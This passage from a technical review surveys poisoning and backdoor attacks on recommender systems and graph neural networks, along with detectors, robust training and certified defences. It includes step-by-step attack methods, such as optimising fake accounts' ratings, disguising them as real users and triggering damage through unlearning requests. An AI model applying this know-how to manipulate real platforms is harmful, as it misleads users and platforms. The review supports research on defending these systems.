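2. He lets the new account's ratings $w$ be any numbers from zero to the maximum and adjusts them step by step to reduce

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{u} \sum_{i \in L_u} g(p_{ui} - p_{ut})$$

3. He keeps the $n$ items with the largest values of $w$ as fillers.
4. He gives the target the top rating, and gives each filler a rating drawn from the range that real users gave it.

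In step 2, $L_u$ is the list of items that the system recommends to user $u$, who has not rated the target $t$. The function $g$ is close to 1 when item $i$ outranks the target and close to 0 when the target outranks it. The sum therefore falls as the target ranks higher in users' lists, while the first term discourages unnecessary ratings. Step 4 makes the fake account resemble a real user's.

The tests used 100,000 film ratings by 943 people and 48,843 ratings of Amazon videos by 5,073 people. The table shows the hit ratio, in per cent, for lists of ten items. "Unpopular" targets had at most five ratings. The simple attack picks filler items at random. The percentages in the headings are the number of fake accounts relative to real ones.

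| Target | No attack | 1%, simple | 1%, optimised | 5%, simple | 5%, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random film | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Unpopular film | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Random video | 0.19 | 3.77 | 6.25 | 26.92 | 29.66 |
| Unpopular video | 0.01 | 3.17 | 5.76 | 25.00 | 28.45 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that adding fake accounts equal to 1% of users can increase a target's hit ratio about 580 times. This figure comes from the last row, where the ratio rises from 0.01% to 5.76%. The starting ratio is equivalent to about half a user, so even a small increase would produce a large multiple. About 51 fake accounts got the video recommended to about 290 people. On the film data, 9 fake accounts got an unpopular film recommended to about 4 people.

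A fairer comparison is with the average item. If every user gets ten recommendations, the average hit ratio is ten divided by the number of items, which is 0.59% for the 1,682 films and 0.09% for the 10,843 videos. With 1% fake accounts, the optimised attack made a randomly chosen film slightly more visible than average, but a randomly chosen video nearly 70 times more visible than average.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the video data is easier to attack because it is sparser. The average video has 4.5 ratings, so the attacker's 51 false ratings far outnumber the real ones. The average film has 59 ratings, and the attacker adds only 9. On the video data, an attacker with enough accounts gains little from knowing the algorithm, as the last two columns show.

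Adding more fillers lowered the hit ratio on the film data, perhaps because each one divides the walk further, but raised it unevenly on the video data.

### Using the same accounts against another recommender

An outsider would rarely know how a recommender works, so Fang and colleagues first hid the jump-back probability from the attacker. This weakened the attack, but it was still much more effective than the simple ones. They then used the same fake accounts against matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item without random walks or message passing.

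With 1% fake accounts, the optimised attack raised the hit ratio of a random video from 0.01% to 41.6%. The simple attack reached 41.4%, so choosing the filler items carefully added almost nothing. The effect of giving many high ratings to an item that had few did carry over. On the film data, the optimised attack raised the hit ratio only from 1.04% to 1.24%, and the simple attack did just as well.

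### Attacks on GNN recommenders

Fang and colleagues left attacks on GNN recommenders such as PinSage to future work. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presented a "graph convolution-based" attack called GOAT. The graph convolution is in the attacker's program, which generates the fake ratings, and the recommender under attack can be of any kind. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless lists GOAT as an attack on graph-based recommenders.

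The GOAT attack requires the average rating of each item and some real users' histories, but no knowledge of the recommender. To make a fake account, the program copies most of its items from a real user's history. One neural network then generates ratings for these items, and is trained to produce ratings that a second network can't tell from real ones. A graph convolution smooths the ratings across items that the same people tend to rate, so that the account does not give only the highest and lowest scores. The account gives the target item four stars instead of five to look less suspicious.

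Wu and colleagues tested GOAT on film ratings from the Chinese site Douban and product ratings from the British site Ciao. The targets had average ratings below 2 and had not appeared in anyone's top ten before the attack. Only one of the four recommenders, NGCF, was a GNN; LightGCN later simplified it. The table shows the hit ratio, in per cent, for a single target in lists of ten.

| Recommender | Douban, 1% fake | Douban, 5% fake | Ciao, 1% fake | Ciao, 5% fake |
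|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR (matrix factorisation) | 0 | 63.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| APR (BPR with adversarial training) | 0 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 47.6 |
| NeuMF (neural network, no graph) | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| NGCF (GNN) | 0.04 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

On Douban, the GNN, NGCF, was the hardest to manipulate at the 5% budget. With 142 fake accounts, the attacker reached about 88 real users through NGCF and about 1,800 through BPR. When the attacker promoted ten items at once, NGCF's average hit ratio stayed below 0.3% on both datasets.

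These results seem to conflict with the common claim that GNN recommenders are more vulnerable than other recommenders. *Anti-FakeU* (2023) reports this greater vulnerability and attributes it to message passing, which spreads the influence of fake accounts through the graph. The GOAT results do not disprove the claim, because Wu and colleagues did not tune the attack to GNNs. Even NGCF's hit ratio of 3.1% is about 120 times that of the average Douban film. But the claim does not hold for every attack.

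BPR passes no messages, so all the damage behind its high figures came through what the model had learned. On citation graphs, poisoning that acted only through a GNN's parameters did little damage. The results probably differ because a fake account in a recommender supplies the labels as well as the links. APR did even worse than BPR, although its training perturbs the parameters to make the model more robust. Wu and colleagues think these perturbations helped it fit the fake accounts' ratings.

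Later attacks target GNNs directly. In *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks* (2023), Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues use a surrogate model, so the attacker does not need the real one. According to *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024), the method generates fake users and their interactions while preserving the correlations found in real data.

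The CLeaR attack, also from 2023, exploits contrastive learning, which many recent GNN recommenders use. Contrastive learning trains the model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same node and different vectors to different nodes. This tends to spread the vectors out evenly, which can bring a target item's vector close to those of more users. CLeaR's fake accounts make the vectors spread out more evenly and raise the target's rank.

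Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, tested these attacks and others against GNN recommenders, using 5% fake accounts and recommendation lists of 50 items. On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, the targets had a hit ratio of 0.19% after the attack by Nguyen Thanh and colleagues and 0.29% after CLeaR. The average film would have a hit ratio of 1.3%, since the data covers about 3,900 films, so the targets were still less visible than average after either attack. CLeaR did better on product-review data from Epinions, with a hit ratio of 1.30%. The comparison does not include hit ratios from before the attacks, so it does not show how much of each figure the fake accounts caused.

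### Choosing victims and using fewer accounts

Some users are much easier to influence than others. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) points out that an attacker who treats all users alike wastes fake accounts. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes two attacks meant to avoid this. UBA calculates how to divide the fake accounts among the users it targets, and DADA concentrates on easily influenced users from varied groups.

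*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* addresses a problem Fang and colleagues had with matrix factorisation, where an attack tuned to one recommender lost its advantage on another. The number of fake users is fixed at 1% in its tests, some of which use LightGCN as the surrogate.

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) makes the most dramatic recent claim. The attacker links one fake user, the trigger, to all the items he wants to promote. In 99% of cases, at least half of the target users reportedly then saw the target item. This result cannot be compared with a 50% hit ratio in the other studies, because the attacker chose the target users, while Fang and colleagues counted all real users.

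The attack also depends on "latent edges" through which the trigger affects both items and users. An ordinary account on a shopping site can create links to items, but generally not to other shoppers. An attack using one account is therefore realistic only if clicks or ratings on items are enough to produce the effect.

### Finding the fake accounts

A platform can look for fake accounts and delete them before it builds the recommender. Fang and colleagues tested a detector that uses only an account's ratings. One of its measures is how far the account's ratings differ from other people's:

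$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|} \sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{o_i}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating, and $o_i$ is its number of ratings. An account that praises an obscure item everyone else dislikes gets a high value. The operator generates 150 fake accounts with the same attack, adds 150 real ones, and trains a classifier on this measure and four similar ones.

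The detector still classified roughly 20% to 50% of the fake accounts as normal. On the video data with 1% fake accounts, it caught about 40 of the 51 fakes but also flagged about 370 real users, so nine out of ten flagged accounts belonged to real users. Removing all flagged accounts cut the hit ratio of a random video from 6.25% to 1.97%. With 5% fake accounts, the detector missed half of them, and removing the flagged accounts cut the hit ratio only from 29.7% to 17.9%.

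Fang and colleagues suggest that larger groups of fake accounts are harder to detect because their ratings are more varied. Another possible reason is that, under the formula, the accounts make one another look less unusual. Suppose a product has two real ratings that average 2 stars. One fake 5-star rating raises the average to 3, so the product adds 2/3 ≈ 0.67 to that account's sum. If ten fake accounts give it 5 stars, the average is 4.5 and the product adds only 0.5/12 ≈ 0.04 to each account's sum.

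Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with other detectors, which improved as the attacker added more fake accounts. With 1% fake accounts, one detector found none of them on Douban and another found hardly any on Ciao. Some of these methods look for groups of similar accounts, and a larger group is probably easier to detect. An operator could therefore use both kinds of detector, since each may catch fake accounts that the other misses.

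Monitoring recommendation quality would not reveal GOAT. Accuracy stayed about the same under attack and sometimes improved, because the fillers imitate real users' tastes and serve as extra training data. Wu and colleagues recommend anonymising users so that an attacker cannot follow individual histories and copy them.

A platform also has information that these datasets lack, such as IP addresses and the order of a user's clicks, but attackers adapt to this too. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that half of the hijacked computers used for fake social media accounts ran fewer than ten accounts each, which makes the accounts harder to link by IP address.

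Making fake accounts behave plausibly can also cost money. GOAT's accounts make about 28 ratings each, so the 142 accounts in the Douban test would make about 4,000. Wu and colleagues note that many services let people rate only what they have bought. On such a service, the attacker would have to pay for about 4,000 purchases, although he could choose cheap items or buy his own product. He would not have to buy anything on a service that learns from clicks.

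Language models could make it easier for fake accounts to behave convincingly. *TH-GNN* (2026) presents a detector for fake accounts run by language-model agents. The detector is a GNN designed for graphs that have several kinds of node and change over time.

### Training that discounts suspicious accounts

Detection never finds every fake account, so some defences change how the recommender learns. Mu and colleagues base their defence on the observation that, early in training, a model's error falls faster on fake accounts than on real ones. They suggest this happens because the fake accounts are few and resemble one another. In a test of the GOAT attack on LightGCN, the 0.5% of data with the lowest error was all fake.

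Simply deleting the data with the lowest error did not work well. The target still appeared in recommendations, and removing more data cut the quality of real users' recommendations by up to 41%. Mu and colleagues' method, Trust-GRS, instead uses the accounts with the lowest error to work out which items the attacker is promoting:

1. It ranks items by how strongly these suspicious accounts link to them, and marks those above a threshold as targets.
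2. It scores every account, including those outside the suspicious group, by the share of its items that are marked.
3. It then trains the recommender with less weight on messages from suspicious nodes.

For an item $v$, LightGCN's message passing then becomes

$$e_v^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_v} \frac{p_u}{\sqrt{|N_v|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}\, e_u^{(k)}$$

where $p_u$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ is real. The same rule applies to messages from items to users. Trust-GRS also adjusts the contrastive learning in a similar way.

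The table shows the hit ratios, in per cent, of targets on Epinions in Mu and colleagues' own tests. PCA and Degree-SAD are older methods of detecting fake accounts.

| Defence | Nguyen Thanh and colleagues' attack | GOAT | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| PCA | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Degree-SAD | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Anti-FakeU | 0.22 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Trust-GRS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

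Trust-GRS also scored zero against the other nine attacks and on both other datasets. But most of the attacks had achieved little even without a defence, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

The formulas also suggest that Trust-GRS works mainly by suppressing the target item's messages. If a fake account has rated one marked item and nine unmarked ones, its estimated probability of being real is still 0.9, so its messages lose only a tenth of their weight, while the marked item's messages lose all of theirs. This is useful if the item is worthless, but an attacker could exploit it by having a group of obviously fake accounts praise a competitor's product until the defence marks it. Mu and colleagues tested only attacks that promote an item, so their results don't show whether this would work.

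### False engagement and poisoned models in live services

The experiments above all used stored datasets, and Fang and colleagues left tests on real-world recommenders to future work. They describe a 2013 study by Xing and colleagues, which found that YouTube, Amazon and Google search were vulnerable to "profile pollution". In this attack, the attacker sets up a web page that makes a visitor's browser send requests to one of these services. The service records the requests as the visitor's own activity and changes that person's recommendations or search results.

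This attack shows that false activity can change what a live service recommends, but it doesn't show that such activity can poison a model. Fang and colleagues class it as manipulation at "testing time" because it alters one person's history without changing the recommender. The altered history could become poisoned training data if the company later trained on it. The attack would be hard to carry out at scale because each victim's own browser has to send the requests.

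False co-visits come closer to poisoning, because they change the stored data from which the system makes everyone's recommendations. Some recommenders count how often people view two items together, and suggest one to anyone who looks at the other. Suppose the item most often viewed with a camera is a case, and 50 people have viewed both. An attacker who views the camera and his own lens together 60 times would make the lens the first suggestion. Yang and colleagues designed attacks on such systems in 2017. Fang and colleagues note that the attacker does not always need accounts, because some of these recommenders count visits from anyone. But these counts are much simpler than a GNN, and nothing else in the data dilutes them.

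Fake reviews are weaker evidence that a recommender was poisoned. If a court or regulator establishes that a seller bought reviews, this proves false engagement, and the reviews may have misled shoppers, but it does not show that a recommender learned from them. The company might have removed the reviews before the next training run, or the recommender might use only purchases. Similarly, a company's report that it blocked a million false clicks shows that people try to manipulate the service and that some of them fail, but not that a recommender learned from false clicks.

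To show that a model was poisoned, the company would have to train it once with the fake activity and once without, then compare the recommendations real users get. An outsider with two similar products could run a weaker test by buying clicks for one and comparing how often each is recommended. Even if the promoted product were recommended more often, the outsider could not tell whether the clicks had changed the model's parameters, the graph, or a simple count of popular items.

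## How realistic the attacks are and how well defences hold

Researchers who simulate an attack decide what the attacker knows and can change. Zügner and Günnemann's attacker could read a whole graph and rewire it. Recent attacks require less knowledge or control, although most still rely on some that an ordinary account holder lacks.

### What an outsider can see and change

An attacker usually needs to see part of the graph to train a surrogate model. Ratings and shares are often public, and anyone can download apps from a store and look up antivirus verdicts on them. Normally only the company running the platform can see clicks and viewing times.

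*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees the entire training graph, on the grounds that public interfaces and crawlers expose large parts of many social and financial networks. The attacker adds his own nodes, with features, links and labels of his choice, but doesn't change other people's links or the model. After the company has trained on these nodes, he asks it to delete his data, which privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may oblige it to do.

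To avoid retraining, the company may use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained parameters to be close to those of a model that never had the data. The attacker designs his nodes so that the model works normally until this adjustment and then loses much of its accuracy. Deleting fake accounts normally reduces the effect of poisoning, but here it triggers the loss of accuracy. The attack depends on the approximation, so a company that retrains from scratch on the remaining graph would avoid it.

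The attacker in *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) knows much less. He doesn't know the target's features, label or neighbours, or what type of GNN the company uses. He targets services where each user adds random noise to their own data before sending it, so the company never sees the true values. The GNN averages over neighbours, which cancels out much of the noise. The attacker registers fake users, gets each target to accept a single link, and chooses what the fake users send.

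The noise itself helps him. In one common method, a true value between −1 and 1 goes out as a number between $-s$ and $s$, where

$$s = \frac{e^{\epsilon/2}+1}{e^{\epsilon/2}-1}$$

and a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\epsilon$ is 1, $s$ is about 4.08. Suppose a target has four real neighbours whose reports average 0. A fake neighbour that sends 4.08 moves the mean to 4.08/5 ≈ 0.82, close to the largest possible true value. The company can't simply reject the report, because an honest user could have sent the same number. With 99 real neighbours, the mean would move by only 0.04.

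He and colleagues found the attack effective on six datasets. The defences they tried, which included looking for unusual nodes and checking whether neighbours resemble each other, had limited effect. But the attack is designed to lower overall accuracy, whereas a hoax publisher or a seller wants to cause one particular error and would probably need to know more about the target.

### Backdoors that leave the labels alone

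Most graph backdoor attacks require the attacker to change the labels of the training nodes that carry the trigger. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) consider this often impractical. Twitter, for example, keeps its labels for fake accounts in a protected internal system.

In one test, three existing backdoor attacks could attach triggers only to training nodes that already had the label the attacker wanted. On PubMed, with 100 poisoned nodes, the triggers worked 38 to 71% of the time, and poisoning 300 nodes barely raised that rate. Xu and Picek's clean-label attack, which uses random graphs as triggers, worked 22% of the time on PubMed and almost never on two larger graphs. A hoax publisher who made true stories spread in an odd pattern might therefore achieve very little.

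This is because, as with the harmless torch app, the model can already predict the correct label without the trigger. When the researchers checked the three nodes that most influenced each model prediction on Cora, only 12 to 42% were trigger nodes.

Their own attack, Ba-Logic, makes the trigger harder to ignore:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean graph. Among the training nodes with the desired label $y_t$, he picks those with the highest score $U(v) = 1 - p(y_t \mid v) - \sum_j p(y_j \mid v) \log p(y_j \mid v)$, where $p$ is the surrogate's predicted probability. The score is high if the surrogate doubts the correct label and is unsure about the alternatives. With two classes, a node at 0.5 scores 1.19 and a node at 0.99 scores 0.07.
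2. A neural network generates a small trigger for each chosen node, based on the node's features.
3. The attacker trains this network until the trigger influences the surrogate's prediction more than the node's real neighbours do, by a set margin.
4. He also trains it to keep the trigger's nodes similar to the node they attach to, so that filters are less likely to remove them.

Ba-Logic's triggers worked about 95 to 100% of the time on four datasets and three types of GNN, and accuracy on clean nodes fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The test nodes were absent from the training graph, so the attack worked through the trained parameters.

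The attacker here can't change labels, but can read them all and attach new nodes to any labelled node. Attaching nodes is plausible for a news story that anyone can share, provided the attacker acts before the platform collects its training data. It is less plausible for an account whose owner has to accept each link, and impossible for an app that someone else wrote. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested citation, social-network and molecule graphs, among others, but no news, call-graph or user–item data.

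### Small graphs and budgets counted in links

Cora and PubMed, the standard test graphs, have thousands of nodes, while Pinterest's graph has billions. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) offers a limited comparison across sizes. When an attack called NTK poisoned a tenth of the labels, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83% to 65% on Cora ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 nodes, but only from 71% to 68% on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes.

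The attack may have done less damage on ogbn-arxiv than on Cora ML for reasons other than the graph's size. The model had training labels for 54% of the nodes on ogbn-arxiv but only 5% on Cora ML, and plentiful labels probably make a model harder to mislead. The NTK attack also can't run directly on a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv, so the researchers attacked it in pieces, which may have weakened the attack. Poisoning 30% of the labels still reduced accuracy on ogbn-arxiv to 47%.

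Attack budgets given as percentages can also mislead when platforms differ in size. Fake accounts equal to 1% of users meant 9 accounts on Fang and colleagues' film data, but would mean 1.9 million on VK. Promoting one obscure item may still take few fake accounts on a large platform, because the attacker only needs to outnumber the item's real links, which may be as few there as on a small platform.

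Most studies count every change as equally costly. A real attacker has a limit on spending instead:

$$\sum_i c_i \le C$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of change $i$ and $C$ is the money available. This can alter which attack is best. Suppose that a share from a bot costs 1 unit and lowers a hoax's score by 0.01, while a share from a trusted account costs 20 units and lowers it by 0.05. An attacker limited to five shares should use the trusted accounts and gets a drop of 0.25 for 100 units. An attacker limited to 100 units should use 100 bots, which would lower the score by up to 1.00 if their effects simply added up. A platform that counts links would call the second attack 20 times larger, though it costs the same.

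Wang and colleagues partly accounted for the cost of attacks by assigning different cost levels to bots, cyborgs and paid workers. A service can make attacks more expensive without changing its GNN, for instance by accepting ratings only from buyers.

### Filtering links and aggregating more carefully

A common defence is to treat some links as unreliable. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes Pro-GNN, which learns a corrected graph together with the model. Pro-GNN relies on false links tending to disturb patterns found in real graphs. Other defences reduce the weight of links between dissimilar nodes, because many attacks add such links.

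Filtering links by how similar their nodes are makes sense in a citation graph, where papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Researchers call this tendency of linked nodes to share a label homophily. Homophily is a poor guide in a call graph, where an ordinary function may call others that do different things. In a user–item graph, every link joins two different kinds of node. LightGCN's nodes have no features to compare, so a filter would need some other measure of similarity.

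Robust aggregation keeps the links but combines the neighbours' messages so that a few extreme ones can't shift the result far. The simplest example replaces the mean with the median. Suppose ten accounts, each with a suspicion score of 0.7, share a hoax, and an attacker adds six with a score of 0.1. The mean falls to 0.475, below the crude detector's threshold of 0.5, but the median is still 0.7, so a detector that uses the median flags the hoax.

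The median fails once fake accounts outnumber the real ones. In the earlier example with four suspicious sharers and six clean-looking ones, the median would be 0.1, lower than the mean. Robust aggregation therefore gives the least protection to new posts and obscure items, which are also the easiest to attack.

### Testing defences against attacks designed for them

Early defences looked effective because researchers mostly tested them against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. For *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues designed attacks specifically for seven of the most popular defences, including ones that clean the graph, change the model or change its training. Against these "adaptive" attacks, most of the defences were no better or only marginally better than a GNN with no defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommended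 adaptive attacks as the standard test for any new defence.

Later results show a similar weakness. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested Ba-Logic against four existing defences and four that they built to stop it. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the trigger worked on ogbn-arxiv, for Ba-Logic and for UGBA, the strongest of the older attacks tested when no defence was used. Neither attack is allowed to change labels.

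| Defence | UGBA | Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 70 | 98 |
| GCN-Prune | 62 | 97 |
| RobustGCN | 44 | 97 |
| GNNGuard | 40 | 95 |
| RIGBD | 0.2 | 93 |
| Purpose-built: gradient masking | 50 | 92 |
| Purpose-built: collaborative defence | 43 | 85 |
| Purpose-built: sampling and masking | 41 | 81 |
| Purpose-built: explainability regularisation | 44 | 80 |

RIGBD, a defence against graph backdoors, stops the UGBA attack almost completely but hardly affects another attack, Ba-Logic. GNNGuard gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, but Ba-Logic's triggers resemble the nodes they attach to. Defences designed for Ba-Logic penalise a model for relying too heavily on a few nodes, which helps somewhat. Researchers who propose an attack have little incentive to find the best defence against it, so others might do better.

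*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can affect how robust a model looks. One test used ElasticGNN, a model designed to resist false links, on a graph called Chameleon. Nettack, a well-known attack that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published in 2018, scored 8.7 with five changed links, where a higher score means more damage. What appears to be a simple random baseline scored 31.7, so testing with Nettack alone would have made ElasticGNN seem much safer than it was.

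### Training on simulated label poisoning

A GNN can also learn from simulated attacks, an approach called adversarial training. The developers of *PhantomCall* and SI2AF did this with altered programs and altered news networks. Bissessur and colleagues apply it to false labels. Their method, CoLAT, is an approximate solution to

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{Y}} \frac{1}{|V_L|} \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(p_i^\theta, \tilde{y}_i\big) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ labels changed}$$

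Here $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $p_i^\theta$ is the model's prediction for node $i$, $\tilde{y}_i$ is the node's possibly altered label, and $\ell$ is the error. The model learns parameters that keep the error low even for the worst choice of $k$ false labels. There are far too many choices to try, so CoLAT repeats these steps:

1. It trains the classifier on the current labels.
2. It trains a second GNN to give linked nodes similar vectors if they have the same label and dissimilar vectors if they don't.
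3. It scores each labelled node by how badly its vector fits those of its neighbours.
4. It takes the $k$ nodes with the worst fit and gives each the label that most increases the classifier's error.

For neighbours with the same label, the mismatch is 1 minus the similarity of their vectors. For neighbours with different labels, it is the amount by which the similarity exceeds a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a node has a similarity of 0.9 to all its neighbours. The node scores 0.1 if its label matches theirs. If someone has falsified its label, it scores 0.4 and CoLAT is more likely to change it.

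When the defence CoLAT changes a false label, it may restore the true one by chance. In one run on the Cora ML dataset, an attack had falsified 28 labels. CoLAT corrected 10 of them, changed 7 to other wrong labels, and falsified 13 that had been correct. Test accuracy still rose by 12%, partly because training on false labels that keep changing makes the model depend less on any one of them.

The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, under an attack called SMulti.

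| Graph | Clean labels: GCN | CoLAT | 10% poisoned: GCN | CoLAT | 30% poisoned: GCN | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 83 | 84 | 67 | 79 | 36 | 67 |
| CiteSeer | 74 | 74 | 67 | 71 | 41 | 59 |
| PubMed | 79 | 82 | 74 | 78 | 50 | 71 |
| Amazon Photo | 89 | 88 | 75 | 84 | 48 | 79 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71 | 71 | 64 | 66 | 21 | 25 |
| Actor | 29 | 28 | 20 | 24 | 11 | 14 |

CoLAT barely lowers accuracy when the labels are clean, and it helps a lot on the small graphs. It helps much less on ogbn-arxiv under this attack, though it raised accuracy there from 47% to 62% when NTK poisoned 30% of the labels. It also does little on Actor, where only 22% of links join nodes of the same class, so disagreement with neighbours is a poor sign of a false label. On CiteSeer, when SMulti poisoned 20% of the labels, an older method designed for accidental errors reached 70% accuracy, compared with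 62% for CoLAT.

These results come from experiments and don't guarantee protection. The three attacks tested (NTK, SMulti and LafAK) all come from earlier work, so they weren't designed to beat CoLAT. An attacker who knew how CoLAT worked might falsify the labels of whole groups of neighbouring nodes so that the labels agreed with one another.

The data came from citation graphs, co-author graphs, Amazon products and film actors. Amazon Photo is the closest to recommendation data, because its links join products that people often buy together. But the task is to sort products into categories, and the graph contains no users.

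### Certification by voting

Tests can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a certified defence gives a guarantee, called a certificate, that covers any attack within a set budget of changes. The best-known certified defence against poisoning, first developed for images, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

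Suppose 50 models vote on an app, and the result is 35 to 15 for "malware". If the attacker corrupts one part of the training data, he controls at most one model, and the worst he can do is move its vote to the other side. That reduces the lead by two. After nine corrupted parts the result is still 26 to 24. After ten it could be a tie, and after eleven "benign" could win. In general, the prediction can't change as long as the number of poisoned items $r$ satisfies

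$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Each poisoned item affects at most one part, so nine items can corrupt at most nine parts, and what they contain doesn't matter.

A certificate of this kind can cover at most half as many poisoned items as there are models, so splitting the data into more parts allows a stronger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. These were split into 1,000 parts of about 50 images each. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and provably safe against 392 false labels.

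### Why graphs are hard to split

Images have no links, so a false label on one image affects only the model that trains on it. If a company splits a graph into groups of nodes, many links will run between groups. Through those links, a poisoned node in one group can influence models trained on other groups, and the proof no longer holds. Deleting the links would avoid this but remove information that message passing needs.

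Gosch and colleagues split the links or labels, instead of the nodes, among several models. Every model uses all the nodes and their features. To certify against false links, they apply a fixed rule that assigns each link to one model, based only on the features of the two nodes it joins. Adding or removing a link therefore affects only that model, both in training and in prediction. A similar rule splits the labels.

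However, each model gets very little data. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so with 50 parts each model has about 160 links for 2,810 nodes, and message passing practically stops. Splitting the 843 training labels into 80 parts leaves each model about 10 labels for seven classes. The vote is then right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the data.

Their method, ST-GPA, has each model fill in the missing data for itself:

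- For labels, it spreads the few known ones along the links to nearby nodes. Then it trains a GNN on the enlarged set and adds that GNN's most confident predictions as further labels.
- For links, it trains a GNN on the few it has and joins pairs of nodes that the GNN confidently puts in the same class. It then trains a second GNN on the denser graph. The added links can outnumber those in the original graph by up to 20 to 1.

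Each model generates labels or links from only its own share of the possibly poisoned data, so one false item still affects only one vote.

### What the certificates guarantee

With no attack, the votes were right about 80% of the time when ST-GPA certified against false labels, 76% against false links, and 67% against both. The 80% is close to an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, so protection against false labels can come with little loss of accuracy.

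Gosch and colleagues used 80 to 500 parts against false labels and 800 against changed links in their main tests. The guarantees therefore cover at most 40 to 250 false labels or 400 changed links, and most predictions lose their guarantee well before that because the models rarely all agree. In a small two-class test on Cora-ML, 66.5% of predictions were correct and provably safe when the attacker could falsify 5% of the labels. That fell to 36.2% when the attacker could falsify 10%. These results were about as good as those of LabelCert, an earlier method that computes exact guarantees but can handle only a few dozen labels in such a test.

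A model with a link certificate also has to beat one that ignores links, since false links can't affect a model that doesn't use them. On Cora-ML, the model without links is right 74% of the time, so a certified GCN can gain only about five percentage points over it. On CiteSeer, the model without links beats an ordinary GCN by 70% to 67%. There is a better reason to protect links on PubMed, where they add more than 10 points. An earlier graph certificate, PGNNCert, scored below the model without links on every graph in the comparison.

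Certifying against both kinds of poisoning is even harder. On the smaller graphs, it works with only about ten parts, which gives almost no guarantee against even one false label or link. On PubMed, it works with 200 parts.

ST-GPA starts to help when about 60% of links join nodes of the same class, and works well when more than 70% do. Its label certificate scales to ogbn-arxiv, which has about 1.2 million links, but inventing links takes too much time and memory on a graph of that size. PinSage's graph was far larger, with 18 billion links.

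The guarantee also assumes that the nodes and their features are genuine. It covers false links between existing accounts, such as shares from accounts the attacker has bought, but not new fake accounts, which are often the easiest for an outsider to add. Gosch and colleagues cite separate work by Lai and colleagues on certificates against added nodes.

### Certificates for apps, stories and recommendations

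Gosch and colleagues tested ST-GPA on citation graphs, Wikipedia articles and Amazon products, but not on news, call-graph or recommendation data. Detectors that give each app or story its own graph don't require splitting a graph, though, because a company could divide the whole graphs among the models as if they were images.

Dataset size would still limit this defence. Better Call Graphs has 10,057 apps, so each of 50 models would have about 200, and the guarantee could cover at most 25 poisoned apps. The clean-label attack on malware classifiers described earlier would need about 750 poisoned apps in a dataset of that size, so the guarantee would not cover it. Monti and colleagues' average training set of 677 stories would give each of 50 models 13 or 14 stories, including two or three fake ones, which is probably too few to learn from. The vote also gives no guarantee against evasion,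 because all the models would judge the same altered app or story.

A company could put each user's whole history into one part of its recommender's training data, so that each fake account would affect only one model. But the 51 fake accounts in Fang and colleagues' video test could, in the worst case, corrupt all 50 models. The company would need to use many more parts or first remove most of the fake accounts.
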